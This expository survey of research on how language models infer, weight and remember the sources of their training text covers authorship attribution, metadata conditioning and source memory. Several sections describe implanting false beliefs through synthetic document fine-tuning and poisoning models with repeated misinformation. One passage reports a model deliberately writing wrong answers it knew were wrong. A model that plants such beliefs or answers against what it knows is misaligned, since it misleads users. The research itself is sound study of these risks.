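In the arithmetic experiment, the model wrote wrong answers for unreliable speakers. For the least reliable speaker, a probe could still read the right answer from the activations 93% of the time, compared with 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model apparently computed both the right and the wrong answer and wrote the one the speaker would give.

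Pretraining rewards a model for recognising sources, because the source helps predict what comes next. When a good predictor recognises a forum post claiming that a tea weakens a drug, it becomes more confident that the next sentence will repeat the claim, including the spelling mistakes, whereas a sceptical person taking the drug would become less confident that the claim is true.

Andreas describes an experiment in which early models answered about 38% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully when given a standard prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories on unrelated subjects. The weights were the same each time, so the models answered less truthfully because they imitated a less reliable author.

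Developers can later fine-tune a chatbot to speak as a reliable author by default. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is fairly easy because the training only has to change which answer the model picks. But a model could learn to speak like a reliable author without learning to doubt an unreliable one.

### Naming the author of an unsigned text

Current models can often identify the person who wrote a text, not just the type of author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written in 2020 for ICML, a machine-learning conference. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active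 Reddit users.

The reviews are the better evidence because they were never public, so the model can't have memorised them along with their authors' names. It must have connected them to other things those people had written, and its accuracy did depend on how much of an author's writing was in its pretraining data. The model may have used more than style, since a review also shows what its author works on and which papers she thinks others should cite.

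Accuracy also depended on how much the model reasoned before answering, so some of its performance may reflect deliberate inference more than a tacit sense of the source. Recognition was even better for text written by AI. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, named the right company for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Models can also identify authors better than specialists can. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models choosing among a few closely related experts identified who wrote an anonymised scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers under the same conditions. But published papers can appear in training data with their authors' names, so unless the texts were new to the models, this result is weaker evidence of inference than the unpublished reviews.

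Some models are less accurate. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) tested openly available models and included samples of the candidate authors' writing in the prompt. The highest accuracy was 43.3%, on one set of authors. Rewording the prompt changed accuracy by up to 16.6 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 36.6.

Naming an author doesn't require judging her reliability. *Beyond URLs* provides more direct evidence on quality. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) placed the same five meaningless tokens before the training documents, then measured attention, which is how strongly a network draws on each earlier token as it reads. Documents of low, medium and high quality produced different patterns of attention to the five tokens, although nobody had labelled any document's quality. Differences in topic and format did not separate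 the patterns as clearly. In learning to predict text, the model had begun to sort it by quality.

### Marking documents with their origin

If inferring the source helps a model learn, telling it the source might help more. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, each of which appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, so the same one rarely appeared twice.

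The junk cut the amount the model could store about the useful people to a twentieth of what it stored without junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token before every useful biography, that rose to half. With the token, the model stored as much after 300 encounters as it did without junk, whereas without the token it still stored somewhat less after 1,000. Nobody told the model what the token meant, so it must have learned from the data that text after the token was worth storing.

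But all the biographies were invented, and the useful ones differed from the junk only in that they were repeated. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a marker. The model had learned which source repeated its content, so a website that published the same falsehood every day would have gained the same advantage.

Allen-Zhu and Li predicted that adding domain names to real web pages would also help. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. *Metadata conditioning* means training a model on documents that begin with information about them, such as the website they came from. Gao and colleagues did this for the first 90% of training and used unmarked documents for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without markers. They scored the model only on predicting the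 document, not the marker.

Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. It scored one percentage point higher than a standard model on average across ten tasks, and as well as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens. They also tried other markers:

| Marker before each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Website's domain name | 56.7 |
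| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Random string in place of each domain name | 56.7 |
| Topic written by another model | 56.6 |
| Domain name, with no unmarked documents at the end | 50.3 |

A random string worked as well as the real name, so the benefit came from learning which documents belonged together. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good sources from bad. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and each score comes from a single training run.

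The model did learn differences between particular sites, and, as with the conspiracy theories, its answers matched the source it was given. It answered 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions correctly with no marker. When the researchers put the domain name of Fact Monster, a trivia site, before the question, the score rose to 60.9%. With the domain name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, it was 53.6%.

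### When does marking the source help?

Other researchers have found smaller or less consistent benefits. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (*URLs Help, Topics Guide*, 2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Adding web addresses raised the average score on nine tasks from 46.7% to 47.8% when the test prompt included five worked examples, but only to 46.9% when it included none. They couldn't reproduce the gain from Gao's method. Adding quality scores didn't help, and combining them with web addresses cancelled the addresses' benefit.

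The quality scores may have been too coarse. The dataset had already excluded pages that scored below 3 out of 5, which left only three possible labels. When Fan, Hashemi and colleagues used scores about ten times finer, the average rose to 47.3%. Combining the finer scores with web addresses still gave no further benefit.

Markers can also help a model decide where a fact applies. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 41.9 billion tokens of news, with or without each article's web address, country and continent. They then told both kinds of model a country and asked questions whose answers depend on it, such as which agency publishes census figures. The larger models, with 3 billion parameters, shifted towards the right answer for both countries in a pair 24.1% of the time if trained with markers and 21.4% if trained without them. The web address provided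 most of the benefit, perhaps because it identifies the news outlet as well as the country.

Some developers already use the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a large released model, was trained with the content type, language, domain and source placed before each example. Labelling lower-quality documents may also work better than discarding them. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found this with quality labels, and *KoCo* (2026) makes a similar case for labelling a wider range of text.

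However, marking sources in training could make a model worse at recognising unmarked ones. A label gives away the source, so the model practises continuing text from a known source but gets less practice at working out the source itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found this problem in models trained on strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars. Up to five labels identified the grammar, and half of the training strings had no labels.

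Given only the first five symbols of an unlabelled string, the models trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time. Those trained with three labels did so 7% of the time, and those trained with all five never did. Probes confirmed that the models trained with three or five labels could barely identify the grammar from so little text. Given 25 symbols, these models completed strings at least as well as the others.

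Tests on real text fit this pattern. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues probed their models for a document's author and quality after up to 100 tokens. The model trained without markers did worst, and models trained with web addresses were among the best. Markers seem to improve recognition when a model has that much text to read. When it has only a single sentence pasted from a forum, a model trained with markers may do worse than one trained without them.

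## Does a model learn less from sources marked as unreliable?

A model can recognise a forum post and still learn as much from it as from a reference work. Training makes the words of both more probable, whether or not they are true. However, how a sentence changes the weights depends on the text before it in the document, including any sign of the document's source. The sentence about the herbal tea could therefore affect a model's later answers more if it follows the name of a medical publisher than if it follows a forum username. Researchers have looked for this effect using meaningless tags, writing styles, famous names and explicit warnings. The tags and styles made a difference, but the names made almost none, and most of the warnings worked only for absurd claims.

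### Learning from a tag's record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave a model two sources that differed only in their track record. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with random strings (aliases), so the model might read that "xyz" was a queen without learning who xyz was. Separate documents, called definitions, each linked an alias to a name and began with a tag, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was another random string that initially meant nothing to the model.

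In the first stage, the model read about 1,000 definitions with each of two tags, along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, so if a definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag never matched the answers. For example, a definition might say that abc was Socrates while the answers said that abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

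In the second stage, the model read about 320 new definitions with each tag and no questions, so nothing rewarded it for treating the tags differently. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as right if it was true of the person in the definition. The model did better on aliases introduced by the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the difference as small but significant, and it held over 20 runs with different random strings. They call the effect *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because it came from ordinary training, not a procedure designed to produce it.

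During training, the model predicted the text of the reliable and unreliable definitions equally well. The two kinds differed only in how much they changed its answers to questions. Similarly, Hovland and Weiss's students learned as much from the articles they distrusted as from the others, but agreed with them less.

The gap between the tags grew as they better predicted which definitions matched the answers, and it disappeared when they had no predictive value. When 95% of the definitions with the good tag were true and 95% of those with the bad tag were false, the model learned more from the good tag's false definitions than from the bad tag's true ones, even though it had also seen answers about those aliases. The tag's overall record outweighed the evidence about the individual alias, as a laureate's name did for the reviewers of the finance paper.

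The effect first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. One reason may be that small models have learned fewer of the facts needed to detect a bad definition, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. But the effect doesn't depend entirely on knowledge from pretraining. The researchers also found a weak version in a small network trained from scratch on number puzzles, and they reproduced the effect in a network that classified images.

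Word order mattered too. If the alias came after the name, the model could hardly answer questions about the alias, whatever the tag. This is an example of the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". If the tag came last, after the alias and then the name, it had no effect on direct questions about who the alias was and only a weak effect on other questions. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so a tag at the end can't influence how it processes the name before it. Human readers are also more open to delayed persuasion if they find out that a source is unreliable only after reading its message.

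The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one, which should not have happened if it had simply learned to trust the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure why it did, and the reliable tag did better when they trained the model on both stages' data together. Perhaps a familiar tag is already associated with a thousand other names, which interfere with a new one. Whatever the cause, the experiment is better evidence that the model gives less weight to a source with a bad record than that it gives more weight to a source with a good one.

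### How earlier training could change later learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main hypothesis concerns the directions in which different documents push the weights. Suppose the model takes one training step on a definition *d*. Its error on a related question *q* then changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_q \cdot \nabla L_d$$

As before, ∇*L* is the gradient and η sets the step length. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and learning the definition reduces the error on the question. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero, and the model can memorise the definition without answering the question any better.

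According to the *gradient alignment* hypothesis, the first stage of training brings the gradients of reliable definitions into line with those of their questions. This does no harm because the definitions agree with the answers, whereas aligning the gradients of unreliable definitions with those of their questions would push the model towards wrong answers. Training in small batches is known to favour weights at which different batches have similar gradients, though less so as the batches get larger. The model would therefore end the first stage with weights at which a training step on any definition with the reliable tag, including a new one, also improves its answers to questions about that definition.

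After the first stage, before the model had trained on the new definitions or their questions, the researchers measured the gradients of both. The two gradients pointed in more similar directions when the definitions had the reliable tag, as the hypothesis predicts. The effect of the tags also weakened as the researchers increased the batch size, and it nearly disappeared when each step used all the data. However, models trained with large batches also answered worse overall, so the gap may have been smaller because they had learned less.

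The alignment result is weaker support than it may seem. By the formula above, a small step on a definition can help with a question only if their gradients align, so measuring the alignment is close to measuring the effect. The result shows that the difference was present before the model read the new definitions, but not what caused it. The proposed cause, the bias of small batches, should bring gradients closer in distance as well as direction. But for the new definitions, the gradients were no closer in distance with the reliable tag and may have been further apart, probably because they were larger.

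The model may instead store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable kind when it answers. A probe failed to read the tag from the model's activations, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the effect at a higher level, as an inference about the source. On this account, the model infers from the answers in the first stage that one tag is reliable, and applies that conclusion to what the tag introduces later. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar reading, in which the tags come to mean something like "true" and "false". They point out that no one could have predicted the result from this reading, because nothing in either stage rewards the model for applying those meanings to new definitions.

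### Which of two conflicting claims does a model learn?

Random tags carry no information about reliability until training links them to reliable or unreliable text, but ordinary text has features that might already affect how much a model learns from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested writing style in *Formality is Favored* by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. A newspaper-style biography might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing, while one written like a novel said Paris. Each version appeared in five wordings. The researchers then checked which version the model assigned a higher probability when the facts were stated in short, plain sentences.

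| Styles in conflict | Model preferred the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report or social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

A score of 50% means no preference. The preferences for formal text were modest and varied with the kind of fact. The model preferred the newspaper's version to the novel's for 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Phrasing the test sentences like a novel did not weaken the preference for newspapers, so the model wasn't just favouring text that resembled the test. Among the other models, Pythia-6.9B preferred newspapers to social media 77.3% of the time, and smaller Pythia models did so less often.

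Li and colleagues suggest that models favour claims with features that, in training, went with agreement between texts. Claims in newspapers tend to match other text, while claims in novels often don't. To test this, they added the names of invented newspapers, divided into two groups, to the biographies. For some people, extra biographies with no named source supported one group's version or the other's. For the rest, the training data contained just one biography from each group, and the two conflicted. When the extra biographies were evenly split, the model had no preference between the groups. When they favoured group A by nine to one, the model also preferred group A's claims about people with no extra biographies.

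In another version, every biography cited the same newspaper, but one group came from volumes numbered below 1,000 and the other from higher volumes. Even here, the model came to favour whichever range had agreed with the extra biographies. As in Krasheninnikov's experiment, position mattered. The model's activations for the two groups separated when the newspaper's name came at the start of a biography, but not when it came at the end.

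The researchers also changed the model's preference between real styles. Fine-tuning with equal support for newspapers and novels removed the preference for newspapers, and nine-to-one support for novels reversed it. So agreement can shape such preferences during fine-tuning, but it may not have created them during pretraining. Formal text may just be easier to learn, since the model learned newspaper and scientific biographies faster even when nothing contradicted them.

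Agreement can favour a falsehood as easily as a truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared with one correct solution and one wrong one. Nothing in the text marked which was which. To measure any preference, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that the generating program could have produced:

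$$S = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here *c* is the probability of the correct solution, *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w*<sub>n</sub> are the probabilities of the wrong ones, and *S* is the correct solution's share of the total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller models did not favor the correct solution. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Its share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and it fell below half mainly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. The correct solution did have an advantage over one false rule, which altered only a single step of each problem, so making errors consistent doesn't always remove that advantage.

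A simpler test would have exaggerated the preference for truth. If a model spreads its probability over a dozen possible errors, the right answer will usually be more probable than any single one of them. When compared with only the one error in the training data, the correct solution was more probable 87% of the time in the 86-million-parameter model. Li and colleagues' scores avoid this problem because each claim had exactly one alternative.

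### Credible names and explicit warnings

Krestnikov's finding about consistent errors is relevant to *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a method for making a model believe a chosen claim. A developer writes a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. Another model generates thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revises them to make them clearer and more consistent. The developer then trains the target model to predict the documents.

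In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the chatbot Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as a claim that a golfer had turned down a move to another tour. Others were subtle technical errors. The most extreme, which the researchers call egregious, included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, the model trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

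The models often applied the false claims to new tasks instead of only repeating them. A model trained to believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F, might use the false temperature when writing software for an oven. Telling a model that its recent training included something false, and asking it to reason from common sense, usually weakened the belief only slightly. Egregiously false beliefs were more fragile. For example, the model trained on the false law of gravity applied it to physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

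To test whether credible sources made the method more effective, the researchers had another model revise the finished documents. One version replaced the invented people and institutions with well-known ones, another used only invented but believable names, and a third had no affiliations or other marks of credibility. The choice of names made no difference to how strongly the model believed the claims.

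Replacing technical terms with everyday language did weaken the model's belief on some tests. The largest drop came when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false worlds. This could be a weaker form of the preference for formal writing that Li and colleagues found. But the revision also made the documents more generic. The descriptions in the test were also technical, so the drop may only reflect that they were less similar to the everyday language the model was trained on.

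Slocum and colleagues then warned the model directly, with a notice above every document saying that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. A longer notice also summarised the false description and pointed out which parts were untrue. In separate tests, they instructed the model to pretend that the claim was true.

| Added to the training text | Effect on belief |
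|---|---|
| Short notice that the document is false | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Notice that it is a fake document from "Makebelievistan" | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Longer notice identifying the false details | Weaker for egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend, above a document | No belief in egregious claims; weaker belief in others on the hardest test |
| Instruction to pretend, at the start of a chat | No belief in any of the claims |

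When the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it identified the warning and answered that they were false. Even without a warning, it rated the documents for most claims as obviously machine-written, yet it treated the claims as true after training on them. A model can therefore identify an unreliable source when asked and still learn from it as if it were reliable. This resembles Gilbert's claim that people accept whatever they understand, although training a model on a document is very different from a person reading one.

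Slocum and colleagues think the instruction to pretend works because it activates a role, and training changes that role while leaving the model's usual truthful behaviour unchanged. The instruction in the chats also included the whole false description, so the model may instead have copied the claim from its context and stored less of it in its weights. The longer notice is evidence against this second explanation, because it also summarised the description but did not protect the model from plausible claims. However, that notice appeared above documents, not chats. Putting a summary in the chats without an instruction to pretend would distinguish the two explanations.

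Some ways of casting doubt on a document may work better than stating that it is false. In an informal experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, the user gabeorosan found that an opening statement that a document was false had little effect on what fine-tuned models believed. The models believed the document's claims significantly less when the text named a known fiction writer as the author or had a credible expert call the claims false. The poster suggests that these framings are closer to what models see in pretraining. Pretraining data includes a lot of fiction with the author named, but probably few documents that are labeled false and then written as if they were true.

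### Why did tags matter when names did not?

The most important difference is probably that Krasheninnikov's model could learn how reliable each tag was by comparing the roughly 1,000 definitions that carried it with other training data. Li's newspaper names likewise had no effect until other biographies favoured one group. Slocum's team implanted a single claim at a time, so the model had no other claims from which to learn whether an invented institution was reliable.

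Other experiments suggest that a model needs to see many examples of a marker before it generalises from it. In Krasheninnikov's image experiment, the effect appeared once the training data included about 50 different definitions, and it grew with more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for facts in the context. The researchers trained a model to accept whatever was inside a special tag, then tested it with facts it had not trained on. The rate at which it believed them rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

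This explanation is less convincing for real institutions, which a model has read about many times in pretraining. If a famous university's name usually appears with accurate claims, adding it to a document should have helped. But documents from other sources, including unreliable ones, also mention famous universities. The revisions changed the people and institutions that appeared in the documents, and these are a weaker sign of origin than a publisher's name at the top. A domain name placed before each document in pretraining is much closer to Krasheninnikov's tags.

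The number of documents may also have hidden an effect. Belief in the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000 documents, and Slocum's team used 40,000. If a warning made the model learn only a quarter as much from each document, it would still learn as much from 40,000 documents with warnings as from 10,000 without them, and the researchers might have seen no difference. Egregious claims needed more documents, so reduced learning would be easier to see there, and the warnings did weaken belief in those claims. The warnings may therefore have reduced learning for every claim, but visibly only for the egregious ones. This argument explains the results for names less well. Belief on the test that compared whole descriptions kept rising beyond 10,000 documents, so an effect of names could have shown up there, but none did.

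The claims' initial plausibility also affected how well the method worked. Across the 24 claims, the probability the model assigned to the false version before training explained about 60% of the variation in belief afterwards on most tests. Under Bayesian reasoning, which applies to people too, doubts about a source matter little when a claim is believable and many documents support it, and more when the claim seems absurd. The model's response to warnings fits this pattern, but a careful reader would also ask whether the documents were independent. All 40,000 documents elaborated one invented description, so together they deserved about as much weight as a single source.

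The model apparently did the opposite. Slocum and colleagues found that making the documents more consistent with the description strengthened belief much more than making them more realistic did. Generating the same number of documents from more varied prompts also made the model apply the claim more widely. Krestnikov's models were similarly unable to reject errors that followed one consistent rule. If a marker gains its influence through agreement, a group of websites that repeat one another could come to look reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories might poison a model in this way, by seeming to support one another.

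Researchers could test these explanations by giving two invented publishers long records, one accurate and one inaccurate, and then having each make the same new claim in anywhere from ten to 40,000 documents. If the record matters and large numbers of documents hide its effect, the accurate publisher's advantage in persuasiveness should be much larger at a few hundred documents than at 40,000. If publishers' names matter only when sources contradict each other, as the sources in Li's experiment did, the two publishers should be equally persuasive at every number of documents.

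### What a direct question can miss

It is hard to measure how much a model has learned from a source, because its direct answers may not match what it does. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each altered fact, and trained matching models on true statements for comparison. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time.

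The models' belief in the false capitals seemed almost complete in direct questions, but it had a much smaller effect on their decisions when the researchers then had them play a game. Each board showed eight cities, including the true and false capitals. Without seeing the board, the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule then chose the city that best fitted the answers. It chose the false capital on only 2.7% to 21.3% of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements.

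Training also changed some choices on the boards without changing the corresponding direct answers. After training on half as many false statements, the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in their direct answers for 15 of the 33 facts tested. But in the smallest model, these 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which training had changed a correct choice to the false capital. The model's preference for the true capital had shrunk almost to zero but had not reversed. A researcher who looked only at direct answers would have concluded that the model had learned nothing false about these facts.

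Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said they had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged only 24 with lighting fires deliberately. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the posts, corrected versions or unrelated text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The posts made up less than 2% of the training text.

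| Training text | Answers claiming arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 |

The model had evidently learned from text written like social media, but the experiment doesn't show whether it learned less than it would have from a newspaper. To test that, the researchers would have needed to put the same false claim in a newspaper's style. Their results do show that a model can learn one part of a claim without another. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. In a further experiment, the model learned the false story from passages containing the phrase "arrests for arson", even when they gave the correct number, 24. It learned the wrong number but not the false story from passages that gave that number and described the charges correctly.

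Training on correct statements did not fully undo the damage either. In one experiment, researchers replaced true statements about capitals with false ones in the training data, then trained the models on correct statements. The models went back to preferring the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but chose correctly on only 10.8% of boards in the game, slightly below the 12.5% expected from chance. After the same corrective training, models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% in the game, and models that had seen them alongside true ones scored 82.7%.

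The corrected models chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. They mostly chose cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one, because their yes-or-no answers had become little better than guesses. This failure differs from that of Johnson and Seifert's readers, who remembered that the closet was empty and still blamed the paint for the smoke.

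## Can a model tell where or when it learned something?

A model's weights contain no list of its sources, but researchers can test its memory for them in three ways. They can ask the model about a claim, such as one about a herbal tea, and use a probe to look for a trace of the claim's origin in the activations. They can ask the model to name the source, such as a reference work or a forum post. They can also check whether the model uses the origin, for example by answering more cautiously because it learned the claim from a forum post. A model could carry a trace it has never learned to report, or name a source that had no influence on its answer.

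### A tag that affected learning and then disappeared

Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model learned more from definitions with a reliable tag, also tested whether the model retained information about the tag. After the first stage of fine-tuning, they asked it questions about the aliases and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict which tag had introduced each alias. They tested the probe on aliases held out from its training, where guessing would be right half the time.

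The probe's success depended on word order. In the main experiment, each definition gave the tag, then the alias, then the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The probe failed on these, and couldn't even detect whether an alias had ever had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra".

This is probably because the model learns to predict text from what comes before it, so it learns to link the alias to the tag only when the tag comes after the alias. As in the reversal curse, a question about xyz leads the model to recall what came after xyz in training but not what came before it.

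Yet the tags affected learning in both orders. A tag can therefore change how much a model learns from a definition even if the model can't recover the tag when it later answers questions about that definition, much like the reader's faint hunch about the tea.

The failed probe also counts against one form of the *selective retrieval* hypothesis, which says that the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to retrieve only the reliable kind. Under this hypothesis, the model would store new definitions with the reliable tag in a similar way to the old ones, so it would retrieve them too. If it did this by working out an alias's tag each time it answered, the probe should have found the tag in the model's activations, but in the standard word order it didn't.

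A refined version of the hypothesis could still be right. Without identifying an alias's tag, the model may search only where it stores reliable definitions and retrieve something random if there is no match. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this plausible but can't explain why a probe wouldn't detect the difference between a real name and noise. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the activations might encode it in a form too complicated for a linear probe to detect.

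### Traces of when a model learned something

Timing seems to leave a clearer trace. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, divided 16,000 famous people into six groups and gave each person a random alias. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about one group after another, going through each group's data five times. Afterwards they asked about every alias in a wording that was new to the model and averaged the activations for each group. In simplified form, they then calculated

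$$\bar{h}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} h_i, \qquad v = \bar{h}_6 - \bar{h}_1, \qquad \text{position of group } k = v \cdot \bar{h}_k$$

Here *h*<sub>i</sub> is the list of activations for one alias, *n*<sub>k</sub> is the number of aliases in group *k*, and *v* is the direction from the first group's average to the last group's. This calculation puts the first and last groups at opposite ends. The other four lined up in the order of training, though the calculation doesn't force them into any order. A direction calculated from only the fifth and sixth groups also put the earlier ones in order. In four runs with different aliases, the lines were roughly parallel, which suggests that the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning.

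The averages could line up even if individual aliases were hard to tell apart, so the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish aliases from the first and last stages. The probes were right more than 90% of the time on aliases not used to train them. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish, especially early ones. When the researchers mixed all six groups together from the start of fine-tuning, the probes did no better than chance. With more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", the probes were about 80% accurate.

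### Recency, amount of training or familiarity?

When the researchers trained the model on one of the six groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so the direction doesn't track when the model was first trained on an alias. The direction also reflects the amount of training, because going through a group's data 15 times instead of five moved the group further toward the recent end. The researchers expect 30 passes through one group to make it look more recent than a later group with three.

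The trace could also be a by-product of how well the model knows an alias, since it has had more time to forget the early ones. In support of this, groups that the model had not yet seen lay at the opposite end from the most recent one, and a direction that separated seen from unseen groups also put the stages in order. If familiarity explains the trace, the model's confidence in its answers should account for much of the signal. To test this, the researchers selected examples from early and late stages that matched on seven measures of the model's output, including its uncertainty, and separately on six measures of its activations. At most points in the question, probes trained on these examples did about as well as probes trained on the same number of random ones. Measures based on sampling the model's possible answers accounted for only a few percentage points.

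None of these explanations accounts for what happened when the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups shuffled together. By then the model had seen every group equally recently and equally often, yet probes could still tell the first group from the last about 63% of the time. The average date of exposure still differed slightly between groups, but that difference shrank with every extra pass, while the probes' accuracy levelled off after the first few. The remaining signal may be left over from earlier training, because further training doesn't necessarily remove a distinction that doesn't hurt the model's performance. The direction is therefore better understood as a mixture of recency and amount of training than as a date.

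The trace is also attached more to the alias than to any particular statement. In another experiment, the researchers included every person in both training stages but asked different questions in each. Probes could tell which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed that signal completely. Such a model might carry a sign that it had read about the tea recently, but hardly any sign of when it read that the tea weakens a drug.

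### Do implanted claims look different inside the model?

A model might also represent a claim differently if a developer implanted it through synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to tell true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to implanted claims. The probe classified most of these claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, but it did so less reliably for egregious claims, such as a false law of gravity.

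In a stricter second test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and also tested 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of these 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the false claims, including those that contradicted basic knowledge. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

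The probes had to treat the implanted true claims as true, so they couldn't succeed just by detecting generated documents or recent training. They probably detected something about the content. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe responded partly to hypothetical scenarios and to how ordinary a text was. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than normal web pages did. The researchers point out that a model can represent a claim differently without disbelieving it. The result also gives little hope that a model could find false claims by their origin. The probes missed most of the plausible falsehoods, which are the ones a reader most needs source memory to catch because their content doesn't reveal that they are false.

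### Training a model to name its source

A model can learn to report some of what a probe detects. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it to identify which stage an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of the aliases left out of this extra training. Under the same correction for guessing that psychologists use for two sources, this means it could identify the stage without guessing for about 60% of them. The extra training gave it no information about these aliases, so it must have learned to use a trace that was already there.

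Naming one of two stages is much easier than naming one document among thousands. Khalifa and colleagues attempted the harder task in 2024 with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Their method, *source-aware training*, has four steps:

1. Give each document an identifier. The team generated 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and built the identifiers from the people's surnames, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".
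2. Continue pretraining on these documents, with the identifier at the start, at the end or after every sentence.
3. Fine-tune the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that end in the right identifier.
4. Test it on the other half, whose identifiers it has met only in pretraining.

Placing the identifier once, at the start or the end, worked poorly. When it comes at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question mentions only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. When the model answered a question correctly, its first choice of document was also correct 47.3% of the time. Replacing the surnames with random numbers lowered this to 39.8%, so the model wasn't relying mainly on clues in the names. However, the researchers restricted its output to real identifiers, so it couldn't invent one.

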